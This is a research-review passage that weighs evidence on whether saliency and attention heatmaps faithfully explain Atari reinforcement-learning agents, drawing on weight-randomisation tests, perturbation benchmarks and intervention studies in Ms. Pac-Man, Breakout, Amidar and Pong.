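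The corridor scanning in Mott and colleagues' maps has a rival explanation too, because the corridors also contain the pellets. Their best evidence that the attention is useful is a comparison with two agents they trained whose attention did not depend on queries from memory. Those agents scored significantly lower in six of seven games. The median score over the seven games was 541% of the human benchmark for the full agent and about 275% for each of the others. Choosing where to look evidently helps the agent play, but the comparison doesn't show whether it looks along corridors to check for ghosts or to find food.

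### Whether the use carries over

When the pellet is on the left, agent B makes the correct move because of the pellet. If the pellet had been on the left in every training game, B would have earned as much as A, and training would have had nothing to correct. An observer who saw only those games could correctly describe B's behaviour in every frame and still be wrong about what it would do next.

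TU Darmstadt's *Current RL agents consistently learn shortcuts* describes such a case, in which Pong agents with perfect scores and intuitive importance maps played worse against a lazier opponent.

Mott and colleagues recognised this problem and tested whether attention to an object influenced the agent's actions or merely accompanied them. In Seaquest, a submarine game, they drew an extra fish into the image at a time and place where no fish appears in training. The agent attended to the fish, moved towards it and fired. The fish existed only in the image, so the shot could not destroy it, and the agent turned back and fired again. Seaquest suits this test because its enemies follow a very specific pattern that an agent could memorise. The result supports the claim that this agent responds to fish in unfamiliar places, but it doesn't extend to the Ms. Pac-Man reading. An equivalent test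 of that reading would draw a ghost into a corridor that the agent was about to enter.

The way observers choose examples makes this gap easier to overlook. Beylier and colleagues warn that interpreting a few selected frames is "prone to post-hoc storytelling and confirmation bias". Observers are more likely to remember and share a clip in which the patch, the pellet and the chase all line up than a minute in which the patch sits on a wall.

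Robert, a contributor to the Alignment Newsletter, draws a milder conclusion about published readings of the maps. He thinks people misinterpret them because they assume the agent reasons like a human and infer its general behaviour from explanations of specific moments. He suggests that many of the researchers' claims would probably hold if they were worded more narrowly. For Breakout, he would replace "the agent understands tunnels" with a claim that the agent has learned to earn more by breaking bricks on the right-hand side, and so attends there when it can send the ball that way. For the power pellet, a similar claim would be that, in this maze and with ghosts approaching from the right, the dot in the lower left corner makes the agent more likely to move down. This claim tells the observer much less than they wanted to know and still goes beyond the heatmap, which shows only the size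 of an effect, but altering a few frames could test it.

### A defence of explaining finished networks

In *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, Oh (2024) argues that explaining a network after training can still produce knowledge, despite such objections. Oh compares networks to human experts, who often make good decisions and then give reasons that do not match how they made them, and cites studies in which experts' attention differed from the reasoning they reported. People trust these experts anyway because their judgement has proved reliable. This is externalist justification, in which a reliable process can justify a belief even if nobody can state the reasons, whereas internalist justification requires reasons that the person can access. In Oh's view, demanding complete, explicit reasons from a network holds it to a standard that human experts do not meet.

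Oh then describes how an imperfect explanation can be useful. Under "mediated understanding", researchers use the explanation to form a hypothesis, refine it with existing knowledge of the subject, and test it by experiment. "Bounded factivity" means that an explanation may simplify, as scientific models do, as long as its limits are explicit. In medicine, for example, a map of what influences a diagnostic model might point researchers to a biological mechanism, which they can check against other evidence.

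This is a good defence of using heatmaps, but it does not justify the observer's conclusion, because Oh requires the experiment and the observer only formed a hypothesis. Oh also limits the argument to scientific research using supervised models, which learn from labelled examples, so it does not cover game-playing agents. The argument also excludes explanation methods that do no better than chance.

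The two cases differ more deeply in what the researchers want to learn. In the medical example, they want to learn about the disease. An explanation that misdescribes the model could still lead them to a real mechanism, which they could confirm in patients without looking at the model again. In Ms. Pac-Man, everyone already knows what power pellets do. The open question is about the agent, and an explanation that fits the rules of the game perfectly may still misdescribe it. The comparison with experts has a similar limit, because a good record justifies trust in an expert's decisions but not in the expert's explanation of them. The record must also cover the kind of case at hand, and the observer has no such record for new situations.

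### Exposing a wrong dependence

Heatmaps are better for detecting that an agent relies on the wrong features than for confirming that it relies on the right ones. A claim that an agent has a general strategy covers many situations, so no single frame can establish it, although a single counterexample can refute it. For example, if someone claims that an agent chooses its moves based only on the ghosts, pellets and walls, one faithful heatmap with a bright patch on the row of spare lives is enough to refute the claim.

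Yang and colleagues' maps of the driving game Enduro provide a real case. The player has to overtake a set number of cars each day, and a counter at the bottom of the screen shows how many remain. For most of the day, the left gaze is on the cars ahead. With 13 cars to go, it moves to the counter, while the right gaze stays on the player's car. Yang and colleagues compare the agent to a runner celebrating before the finish line. They never saw it crash during this stretch, but acknowledge that this might be because the game is deterministic. If so, the agent may be driving the last part of the course partly from memory, which is more worrying than early celebration. The heatmap does not establish this, but unlike the score, it shows where a researcher could change the traffic to test it.

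Heatmaps used this way must still be faithful, and a surprising patch does not always indicate a fault. Mott and colleagues found that their agents often attend to the score display, which they consider reasonable because the score matters for estimating value. A bright score counter may therefore be harmless in a map of the value estimate but suspicious in a map of the action scores. The agent may also rely on something in a dark region, since maps can miss redundant cues.

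Beylier and colleagues show how to follow up such a lead. They trained agents on a version of Pong with two balls and measured how much relevance each ball received. They then tested whether agents preferred the ball they attended to by giving 20 agents 100 trials each in which the paddle could reach either ball but not both. They also swapped the balls' colours, in case the agents were responding to pixel brightness rather than to how each ball behaved.

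## Whether a saliency map reflects the network it describes

The first premise of the power pellet argument was that the heatmap is faithful to the network. This is hard to check because nobody has the correct map to compare it with. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) point out in *A Differentiable Atari VCS* that a saliency map of a deep network can be "plausible, confident, and wrong with no way to tell". Most tests of faithfulness are therefore indirect. Researchers damage the network and see whether the map changes, or give the network only the pixels the map ranks highest and check whether its output stays the same.

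### Scrambling the weights

Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so replacing them with random numbers should completely change a faithful map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomised the layers one after another, starting with the one nearest the output, until nothing learned remained. In Inception v3, their largest network, this took 17 stages. They also tried randomising a single layer while leaving the others intact. After each change, they redrew the map and measured how closely it resembled the original.

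Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed, so both methods passed. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed, because their maps stayed almost the same no matter how much of the network had been randomized. This is a problem for work on agents, because guided backpropagation gave Rosynski and colleagues their best results.

Two other methods gave mixed results. Gradient times input multiplies the gradient at each pixel by the pixel's value. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over a series of images between a blank one and the real one, then multiplies by the difference between the two. Scrambling the top layers destroyed the pattern of positive and negative scores, but the outline of a bird in a photograph was still visible after several more stages of scrambling. The outline survived because of the multiplication. A black pixel has the value 0, so its score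 is 0 whatever the weights are, while pixels on a bright object nearly always get some score. Adebayo and colleagues saw the effect most clearly in handwritten digits on a black background, and many Atari screens are also mostly black. Beylier and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation, a common form of which is equivalent to gradient times input in some networks, so it can have the same weakness.

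Edges can also make a saliency map look convincing. In a network with one layer of filters, the gradient at a pixel depends on which neighbouring filter responses are active. The pattern of active responses is the same throughout a uniform area but changes at an edge, so the edge shows up in the map even if the filter is random. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced images strikingly similar to some saliency maps.

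In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of them. Its accuracy on new images was no better than chance. Gradient maps of this network differed substantially from those of a network trained on the correct labels. Maps from integrated gradients also changed, but still showed the digit clearly enough that an analyst might have mistaken them for legitimate explanations.

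The verdict on guided backpropagation may be too harsh. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome of the weight test depends on the images. In its experiments, each picture had two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and one network was trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. A photograph with a single object in the middle can't reveal this, because a map of any network tends to highlight that object. A game screen has many objects, so it is more like the two-object pictures, but the result comes from classifiers rather than agents.

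### Five methods on four games

Huber, Limmer and André ran the weight test on agents in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (final version 2022). They trained DQN agents on two games that DQN plays very well (Breakout and Space Invaders) and two that it plays badly (Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite). They tested occlusion sensitivity, RISE, LIME, SARFA and the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues, which they call noise sensitivity. For each game, they drew maps for 1,000 frames, scrambled the network layer by layer starting from the output, and compared the maps on three similarity measures. Pairs of unrelated random maps averaged below 0.04 on all three.

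Most of the methods depended on the learned weights about as strongly as the best gradient methods do. LIME's result on one measure looked suspicious but was probably harmless, because LIME divides the frame into the same segments before and after the weights are scrambled, and that measure picks up the segments' edges. Noise sensitivity had a real problem, since its maps changed little when the output layer was random, although that layer has the greatest effect on what the agent does. Replacing the blur with black circles made hardly any difference, but scoring only the chosen action, instead of adding up the squared changes for all actions, fixed most of the problem.

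A short calculation suggests why. The output layer computes its scores as Wh + b, where h is the activity of the last hidden layer. If blurring a region changes h by Δh, the scores change by WΔh, and noise sensitivity is ½‖WΔh‖². If there are K actions and the entries of W are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance σ², the average of this expression is ½Kσ²‖Δh‖². Apart from a constant factor, the map then shows how much the blur changes the hidden layer, regardless of the particular weights in W. The change in a single action's score, wₐ·Δh, does depend on how that action's weights align with Δh, so a map of this change would be different with new weights.

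The second test measured whether the pixels that a map ranks highest matter to the agent. Huber and colleagues covered the whole frame with either black or random noise, then uncovered 84 pixels at a time (about 1.2% of the frame), starting with the highest-ranked. If the map is right, the output should rise early, which gives a large area under the curve. They measured two outputs. One was the Q-value of the chosen action divided by its value on the intact frame, which represents the agent's estimate of its situation. The other was that action's advantage (its Q-value minus the average over all actions), which represents the agent's preference among moves.

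The mean areas for Ms. Pac-Man were:

| Method | Q-value, black | Advantage, black | Q-value, noise | Advantage, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, black patches | 3.08 | 1.23 | 0.54 | −0.52 |
| Occlusion, grey patches | 0.32 | −0.13 | 2.98 | 0.44 |
| SARFA, black circles | 0.83 | 1.70 | 0.76 | −0.74 |
| SARFA, blurred circles | 0.62 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| Noise sensitivity | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.75 | −0.03 |
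| RISE | 1.01 | 0.21 | 1.10 | −0.01 |
| LIME, three versions | 2.47 to 2.83 | 0.64 to 0.94 | 0.46 to 0.67 | −0.44 to −0.36 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.85 | −0.22 |

Occlusion was best at finding the pixels that matter to the Q-value, and SARFA was best at finding those that matter to the choice of move. But each did well only when the way it altered the frame suited the way the test covered the frame. When the patches were changed from black to grey, occlusion fell from the top of the first column to below a random map. The scores also vary a lot between frames. The score of 3.08, for example, has a standard deviation of 3.2.

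The best method in each game, with the random map's score in brackets, was:

| Game | Q-value, black | Advantage, black | Q-value, noise | Advantage, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | Occlusion 3.08 (0.53) | SARFA 1.70 (0.06) | Occlusion, grey 2.98 (0.85) | SARFA, blur 1.12 (−0.22) |
| Frostbite | Occlusion 5.65 (0.51) | SARFA 1.22 (0.16) | Occlusion, grey 3.54 (0.88) | SARFA, blur 0.73 (0.40) |
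| Space Invaders | LIME 1.11 (0.56) | SARFA 0.59 (0.13) | Occlusion, grey 0.07 (−1.10) | Occlusion, grey 1.04 (0.89) |
| Breakout | LIME 7.48 (2.13) | LIME 0.71 (0.07) | LIME −0.48 (−2.21) | RISE 0.85 (−0.76) |

Noise sensitivity, the best-known method designed for Atari agents, did not come first in any of the 16 comparisons. RISE came closest to performing well in all of them, but it was usually far behind the best method. If anything, these results overstate how well the methods perform, because Huber and colleagues searched 4,918 combinations of settings for ones that did well on this same measure, within a limit of three seconds per map.

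They conclude that none of the methods identifies "the most relevant region" in general, and that each answers a narrower question. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, most of the methods often highlighted the score counter, but none of the SARFA maps they looked at did. Both kinds of map could be right, because the score matters for estimating value but not for choosing a move.

### Frames that the game never produces

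In the first column of each table, every curve ends at 1 because the frame is intact by then, so an average of 3.08 or 5.65 means that the agent often gave partly blacked-out frames a much higher Q-value than the real frame. With other games and coverings, the values were negative. Training only makes a network's output meaningful on frames like those in its games, and a half-covered screen is very different from those frames.

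Unnatural images can distort saliency maps as well as the test used to check them. When a perturbation method blurs or masks a region and the network's output changes sharply, the network may have relied on the object there, or it may have reacted to the strange image. The saliency score is the same in both cases. Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024) raise this objection to perturbation methods for agents in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*. Some gradient methods have the same problem. Integrated gradients uses faded versions of the frame, and SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy ones. A plain gradient uses only the real frame, but it describes only the effect of tiny changes.

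The problem is worse when the edit produces a frame the agent is unlikely to see in play, such as one with a black square over half a ghost and part of a wall. Painting over one pellet in the background colour is less of a problem, because pellets disappear all the time and the agent could easily see the resulting frame.

### What a bright cell contains

Attention maps avoid this problem because drawing one does not require changing the frame. But the attention weights apply to cells of an internal grid, while the viewer sees the weights laid over pixels.

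In the agent built by Mott and colleagues, each cell takes input from a 36-by-36-pixel patch of the screen, but the cells are only about 8 pixels apart, so the square that lights up covers about 5% of that patch. Because the patches overlap, information about a ghost is available in around 20 different cells. Training doesn't push the network to store that information in the cell centered on the ghost, so the network could get it by attending to a cell over an empty corridor.

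A dark area is equally ambiguous, because the pixels under a cell with almost no weight may still affect the decision through a neighbouring cell. A bright cell may reflect something that has since left the screen, because the grid retains information from earlier frames.

Nikulin and colleagues draw each weight over the whole patch, which shows the location more accurately but still leaves out information that arrives through memory. To find out which pixels the network used, a researcher would have to change pixels in both the current frame and earlier ones and see whether the agent's output changes.

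### Planting the answer

Some of these doubts would disappear if researchers knew beforehand what a network relies on. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper and coauthors trained two image classifiers to give a particular wrong answer whenever a small patch, called a trojan trigger, appeared in the picture. The correct map for a picture with the trigger should therefore be roughly bright on the patch and dark elsewhere. They applied 16 off-the-shelf methods to 100 such pictures and calculated the pixel-by-pixel correlation between each map and the patch's true location.

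Only occlusion consistently beat an edge detector. Plain gradients, LIME and three other methods beat it on average, but by modest amounts. The researchers add that occlusion is known to struggle with very small or very large features and with features that work in combination. The scoring is rather strict, because a map that highlighted only one corner of the trigger would get a low correlation even though it might still lead an engineer to the fault. Even so, losing to an edge detector is a poor result for methods that people use to find faults.

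This test doesn't transfer directly to agents because, as Huber and colleagues note, reinforcement learning has no fixed dataset in which to plant a feature, and it isn't clear how an agent's long-term decisions should respond to one. Maier and colleagues observe that when Greydanus and colleagues described the strategies of Atari agents, they verified the maps only in a case where they had inserted the feature themselves.

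Maier and colleagues propose studying the Atari console itself instead. They rebuilt it in software twice, matching the standard emulator's memory and screen exactly on all 64 supported games, and made every step differentiable so that gradient methods can run on it. The console is complicated, but its workings are fully known, so a researcher could check whether a method traces a pixel back to the right byte of the game's program. In 2017 Jonas and Kording ran a similar test, applying the standard methods of neuroscience to a microprocessor of the same family as the Atari's. They found structure that looked meaningful but did not recover how the chip is organised. So far the new emulator has been used only for a qualitative study of gradients on the path from joystick to screen. Those gradients come from a smoothed approximation of the console's binary logic. Failure on the console would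 count against a method, but because the console is not a trained network, a method that worked there could still fail on an agent.

### Predicting the move from the map

Another approach is to treat the map as a prediction of what the agent will do. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Behavior-Level Explanation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call their version λ-alignment. It works like this:

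1. For every feature in the frame, such as a pellet, compute its saliency score for each of the possible moves, and label the feature with the move that gets the highest score.
2. Count the labels on all features within λ steps of the agent. The most common label is the predicted move.
3. Compare the prediction with the agent's actual move. The λ-alignment is the share of frames in which the two agree.

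The test used 7,419 frames from a simplified Pac-Man whose agent won 90% of its games. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Occlusion did best for pellets, ghosts and edible ghosts at most distances. Gradient methods did worse at every distance, and SmoothGrad sometimes fell below chance for pellets. In one frame, the gradient methods labelled each pellet with a move that would not have reached it. The researchers also ran the measure on Breakout and Space Invaders.

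Occlusion had an advantage here that it lacks on a real Atari screen, because this agent's input is a grid of zeros and ones marking where each object is. Setting a pellet's entry to zero removes only that pellet and usually leaves a position that could occur in the game.

A map can also have high alignment without being faithful to the network. A map that ignored the network and labeled each nearby pellet with its direction from the agent would predict many moves of any agent that eats pellets. High alignment means that a map contains useful information about the agent's moves, but some of that information may come from the layout of the game.

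An agent that won 49% of its games had much higher alignment on power pellets, which this version of the game calls capsules, than the agents that won 0%, 8% or 90%. Chen and colleagues infer that it tended to win by eating capsules so that it could eat the ghosts. The alignment supports a link between capsules and the agent's moves, but it doesn't show that the agent went to the capsules in order to eat the ghosts.

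### Recent scores for agents

Zuo and colleagues measured faithfulness more directly. They kept the parts of the frame that a map highlights, replaced the rest with background, and counted how often the agent still chose the same action. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent chose the same action 46.1% of the time with maps from Greydanus and colleagues' method, 42.4% with SARFA, 92.6% with RISE, and 98.7% with VisionMask, Zuo and colleagues' own method.

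These scores overstate the gap between the methods. VisionMask is a second network trained to produce masks under which the agent keeps its action, which is nearly what the score measures. RISE does well largely because its maps are bright across almost the whole frame, so little gets hidden. The two older methods measure the effect of removing one region, and a region can matter a great deal without being enough on its own to determine the move. They also do far better elsewhere. On a simulated motorway, SARFA reached 97.6% and VisionMask 98.1%. Still, the low figures for Ms. Pac-Man show that a viewer should not assume the bright parts of those maps contain everything the agent needed.

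Beylier and colleagues (2025) accept that the right map is unknown and try to limit how much this affects their conclusions. Because their labelled frames stay the same throughout training, any change in an object's relevance must come from the weights and not from the object's size, colour or edges. This is like the scrambling test in reverse, since the weights change through learning instead of being scrambled. They also repeat their main results with gradient and perturbation maps. Agreement between methods is reassuring, although different methods can miss the same things, such as redundant cues.

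### What a passing method has shown

The worst results concern particular gradient methods. Perturbation methods mostly passed the weight test on agents, and one of them, occlusion, did well in the Atari benchmark, the trigger test and the Pac-Man test. The Atari and Pac-Man tests favour occlusion somewhat because they involve covering or deleting parts of the input, as occlusion itself does. The trigger test doesn't give it that advantage, and occlusion still came first. Anyone choosing a method has good reason to start with occlusion.

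A saliency map can pass the weight test and still be wrong, because the test shows only that the map depends on what the network learned. A program that turned the weights into random speckles would also pass. Huber and colleagues say that the test finds methods that do not work at all but does not measure how well the others work.

There is more reason to trust perturbation maps, because each score is the result of an experiment on the actual network. If blacking out a patch lowers the Q-value of going left by 3, that is a fact about the network, however odd the altered frame. But blacking out the patch may not be equivalent to removing the object. Painting over a power pellet in an empty corridor with the corridor's colour comes close, because the agent has seen that corridor without the pellet every time it has eaten it.

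## Whether attention to an object shows a strategy about it

If a saliency map is faithful, a bright object is one the agent responds to, but an observer still has to infer the agent's strategy from that. The two imaginary agents with identical heatmaps, one heading for the pellet and the other going left whenever it sees a pellet, show that this inference can fail. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen examined how researchers make the inference in practice and tested it on real agents.

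### How often researchers checked

In a review of 90 papers that cited one of the main saliency methods, 11 used the maps to make claims about how an agent plays. Those 11 papers make 46 such claims, all of which treat the bright areas as the agent's focus. Of the 46 claims, 40 also explain the agent's behaviour, and 3 come with an experiment.

| | Gradient maps | Perturbation maps | Object maps | Attention maps |
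|---|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 21 | 11 | 5 | 9 |
| With an explanation | 19 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| With an experiment | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The claims are not independent, since 17 of them come from Yang and colleagues' paper on "gazes". Leaving that paper out would only raise the share of claims with an experiment from 7% to 10%. The count also slightly understates how much Mott and colleagues tested. The list marks all six of their claims as untested, including one about attending to enemies, although their paper describes the test with the extra fish in Seaquest.

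One of the three experiments shows that a check can be simple. In Seaquest, the player's submarine has to surface for air. Rupprecht and colleagues generated screens that would make a trained agent favour each action, and for every action, many of the screens showed a low oxygen meter. They inferred that the agent had not learned to surface when it ran out of air. They checked this by letting the agent play, and found that it mostly died of suffocation, not from hitting enemies.

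Other claims are hard to test. One is that an agent noticed a diver in Seaquest but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues ask what observation could show this to be false. They suspect that such claims come from the way people learn games. People sort objects into classes and work out how the classes interact, and they expect a network to have done the same.

### Turning a reading into a claim that can fail

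Their remedy is to write every claim in the same form:

{objects X} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}

R is something the network computes from the pixels, such as whether there is a gap in the wall. For the Breakout tunnel, the claim is that the salient bricks show the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, and that this makes it move the paddle to hit the ball towards the tunnel.

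For the power pellet, X is the pellet and the ghosts, R is the fact that eating the pellet makes ghosts edible, and B is leaving the pellet alone until ghosts are close, then eating it and chasing them. This version of the claim predicts that the agent will walk past a power pellet when the ghosts are far away, which the observer's clip did not show.

To test a claim, Atrey and colleagues change the state of the game and redraw the map. They use ToyBox, a reimplementation of several Atari games that lets a researcher set the position of every object. The trained network stays the same throughout. If R is the reason X is bright, X should therefore stay bright in any new situation where R still applies. They distinguish three kinds of intervention:

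| Intervention | Changes the pixels | Changes the game state | Changes the concept under test | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Yes | No | No | Adding noise to the image |
| Semantics-preserving | Yes | Yes | No | Mirroring a symmetrical scene |
| Fat-hand | Yes | Yes | Yes | Teleporting the player to a new position |

The blurs and masks behind most saliency maps are distortions. Semantics-preserving changes are the useful ones for testing a claim.

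Researchers can easily make a fat-hand intervention, which changes more than they intended. In the power pellet clip, for example, moving the ghosts away would make them less of a threat, but it would also reopen the route to the other dots. If the agent then ignored the power pellet, we wouldn't know which change caused this.

Atrey and colleagues ran three case studies on Breakout and Amidar, a game like Pac-Man in which the player must cover every passage while avoiding enemies. They trained the agents with A2C, an actor-critic method, using the same network layout as DQN. For each altered state, they drew gradient, perturbation and object maps.

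### Moving the tunnel in Breakout

The Breakout study started with a frame where the tunnel was bright in the heatmap and the paddle was on the right. The tunnel dimmed when the researchers slid the bricks left and brightened when they slid them right.

This alone doesn't refute the claim, because sliding the bricks changes the distance between the tunnel and the paddle, and an agent that aims at tunnels might reasonably give less weight to one that is out of reach. So the researchers also moved the ball and paddle to the left along with the bricks, and in another version they mirrored all three. Mirroring keeps every distance between ball, paddle and tunnel the same, yet the pattern of brightness around the tunnel still changed. For this agent, the brightness depended heavily on the tunnel's position on the screen.

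The evidence consists of example frames and curves without summary statistics. More importantly, the study measured only saliency. It did not test whether the agent would send the ball into the relocated tunnel if it played on, and the map could change without any change in strategy. For example, an agent that always favours moving towards the pellet might have logits of (2, 0, 0, 0) when the pellet is on the left and (0, 4, 0, 0) when it is on the right. If blurring the pellet away reduces all the logits to 0, the squared-difference score is 2 in the first case and 8 in the second. The pellet is four times as bright on the right, although the agent's most likely move is towards it in both cases, with probabilities of 71% and 95%. The Breakout result therefore undermines the tunnel's brightness as evidence of aiming, but does not establish whether the agent aims.

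### Changing the score display in Amidar

In Amidar, the number showing the player's score was often as bright as the player's own figure. Because the game is deterministic, one possible reason is that the agent had learned a kind of lookup table, using the current score to tell how far along its usual route it was. The researchers altered the displayed number in four ways and averaged 50 runs of 1,000 timesteps for each. They then calculated how closely changes in the agent's reward went with changes in the brightness of the score. The correlations were:

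| Change to the displayed score | Object maps | Perturbation maps | Gradient maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | not given |
| Random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed at a number from 0 to 200 | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Starts at 3,000 and falls by 1 to 20 every step | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

All four interventions changed the agent's reward, usually because it died early, and hurt its performance by different amounts. But the saliency on the score display stayed close to its usual course. Atrey and colleagues conclude that the same saliency map is compatible with quite different play.

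The researchers describe the correlations for object maps as insignificant in all but one case, but their table gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. This discrepancy doesn't matter much, because the p-values treat 1,000 successive timesteps as independent, which they are not. The researchers also set the brightness to zero once an agent had died, which could produce a correlation with reward by itself. Even the largest correlation, 0.286, means that one quantity accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the other.

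This result can also be read more favourably. The map indicated that the agent depended on the score display, which a person could ignore without playing any worse, and the experiment confirmed that tampering with the display hurt the agent's performance. Without the map, few people would have thought to scramble the score. But the map couldn't show how the agent used the score, or which changes to it would do the most damage.

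### Moving the enemies in Amidar

The researchers watched the saliency maps and thought that enemies got brighter as they approached the player. This suggests that the agent has learned to identify nearby enemies and avoid them. The researchers first measured distance and brightness over 1,000 frames of normal play, then moved enemies nearer or farther away and measured again. A negative correlation between distance and brightness means that nearer enemies are brighter.

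| Enemy | Object maps, normal play | Object maps, enemy moved | Perturbation maps, normal play | Perturbation maps, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

(The −0.298 is probably a misprint for −0.030, because its p-value is 0.35.)

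Atrey and colleagues say that there is no correlation between an enemy's brightness and its distance from the player. This is roughly true of the object maps, apart from enemy 4, but in the perturbation maps all five enemies were somewhat brighter when they were near. The impression that the agent attends more to nearby enemies therefore had some basis. The link nearly disappeared when the researchers moved the enemies. Only enemy 1 still showed it, and weakly, although the samples for the other four were smaller. Perhaps enemies tended to be near the player at particular places in the maze, and the agent was responding to those places.

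As with the tunnel, the study did not check whether the agent avoided the enemies after they had moved. Distance may also be the wrong thing to measure. An approaching enemy five steps away is more dangerous than a retreating enemy two steps away, so an agent that avoided enemies perfectly might show little correlation between brightness and distance.

All three studies concern two deterministic games and one type of agent, which has no memory of frames earlier than those in its input. Atrey and colleagues call their choice of agent arbitrary and present the method as the main contribution. They recommend using saliency maps for exploration, to suggest hypotheses that experiments can then test. Their results support this advice well but don't establish how often a typical reading of a heatmap is wrong, which would require the same tests on many agents.

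### Adding an object and watching the agent

*Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks* (Annasamy and Sycara, 2018) describes the other two experiments in the survey, which, unlike the tunnel study, examine what the agent does. The network converts the screen into 256 numbers and compares these with 20 stored "keys" for each action. Every key has a fixed value between −25 and 25, and the Q-value of an action is the average of its keys' values, weighted by how well each key matches the screen. A second part of the network learns to redraw the screen from the 256 numbers, so researchers can use it to turn a key into a picture.

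For Ms. Pac-Man, the pictures of keys with a value of 25 had yellow blobs in many places. Annasamy and Sycara suspected that the agent had memorised the player's positions and the move that led to reward at each one. They tested this by placing an extra pellet right beside a route the agent had followed in training. The agent left the pellet uneaten and repeated the same moves with high confidence. In Space Invaders, the agent habitually shot from the far left, which worked when the remaining aliens formed a certain triangle. When the researchers turned the triangle upside down, the agent still shot from the left and failed to clear the aliens.

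The Ms. Pac-Man agent averaged 6,132 points in training, compared with 2,251 for an improved version of DQN trained for the same number of frames, so it was not a weak player. However, the tests are hand-made examples, and the paper doesn't report how many altered screens the agent failed on. Skipping a 10-point pellet could sometimes be sensible, though it is harder to see why an agent would skip one right next to its path.

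In another example, which bears more directly on heatmaps, they merged several training screens into one impossible screen by keeping the brightest value at each pixel. The network strongly favoured four moves at once, one from each original screen. The saliency map for each move highlighted almost the same region as it had in that move's original screen. The researchers take this to mean that the network recognised where the player's figure stood without relating it to anything else. If so, the maps correctly marked the figure, which any skilled player would watch, but the agent was using it to look up a memorised move.

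Mott and colleagues' agent, by contrast, attacked the extra fish they sent in from the left in Seaquest. This is better evidence than a map alone, because it links a change in the scene to both attention and action. But the paper shows only one sequence, with no success rate or comparison with other objects. An agent that fires at anything swimming in from the side would have behaved the same way. Adding a diver, whom the player is supposed to rescue, could have ruled this out. The same test would also help clarify what it means to claim that an agent "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

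The pellet and fish results are compatible because the agents had different designs and played different games. Researchers have to determine separately for each agent and object whether the agent has a general strategy about that object.

### Hiding the opponent in Pong

The clearest case of a sensible heatmap being misread comes from Pong. The player and a computer-controlled opponent each move a paddle up and down to return a ball, so the game has only three moving objects. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) reports the case and presents agents that a person can inspect. Such an agent receives a list of objects, computes relations such as the distance between two of them, and picks its action with a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions.

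The tree of one Pong agent compared the heights of the two paddles and made little use of the ball's position. Surprised by this, the researchers examined the opponent's movement and found that the game makes its paddle follow the ball's height with a slight delay. Over 100,000 frames, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 99.6%. An agent that copies the opponent's height will therefore usually be in the right place to hit the ball. The opponent may even be the better guide, because the ball flickers on the screen.

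Delfosse and colleagues then tested ordinary deep networks, whose importance maps highlighted the player, the ball and the opponent. On the normal game, these agents averaged 16.4, compared with 14.6 for a human and −20.7 for random moves. When the researchers made the opponent invisible but left its play unchanged, the agents' scores fell to about the level of random play. DQN agents' scores fell similarly. Inspectable agents trained without any information about the opponent played both versions well, which shows that the altered game was still winnable.

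Delfosse and colleagues say that this calls into question both the faithfulness of such maps and their level of detail. The level of detail seems to be the bigger problem, because the map correctly marked the opponent as important without showing why. A viewer who knows Pong will assume that the agent watches the opponent to aim past it, but the agent may be watching it to locate the ball.

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen and why the result needs careful reading. Suppose an agent moves its paddle to the height w × (ball height) + (1 − w) × (opponent height). The ball is at height 100, and in normal play the opponent is too. An object's saliency score is half the squared change in the paddle's target height when that object disappears and its height counts as 0.

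| Agent | Saliency of ball | Saliency of opponent | Target, normal play | Target, opponent hidden | Target, opponent stuck at 130 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball only (w = 1) | 5,000 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mostly ball (w = 0.8) | 3,200 | 200 | 100 | 80 | 106 |
| Half and half (w = 0.5) | 1,250 | 1,250 | 100 | 50 | 115 |
| Opponent only (w = 0) | 0 | 5,000 | 100 | 0 | 130 |

All four agents play identically in the normal game. The paddle is 16 pixels high, so it misses the ball if its centre is more than about 8 pixels off. With the opponent hidden, every agent except the first misses, even one that relies mostly on the ball and has a saliency map in which the ball is 16 times as bright as the opponent. The real agents' failure when the opponent is hidden therefore proves that they needed to see the opponent, but not that they ignored the ball.

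The last column describes a gentler test, in which the opponent stays visible but stops following the ball. The agent that relies mostly on the ball still hits it. Delfosse and colleagues built a similar version of Pong, with a "lazy" opponent that stops moving after it returns the ball. The page on shortcuts from their university, TU Darmstadt, reports that agents play worse in this version. An agent might fail on a screen without an opponent simply because it never saw one in training, but the lazy version keeps every object on the screen.

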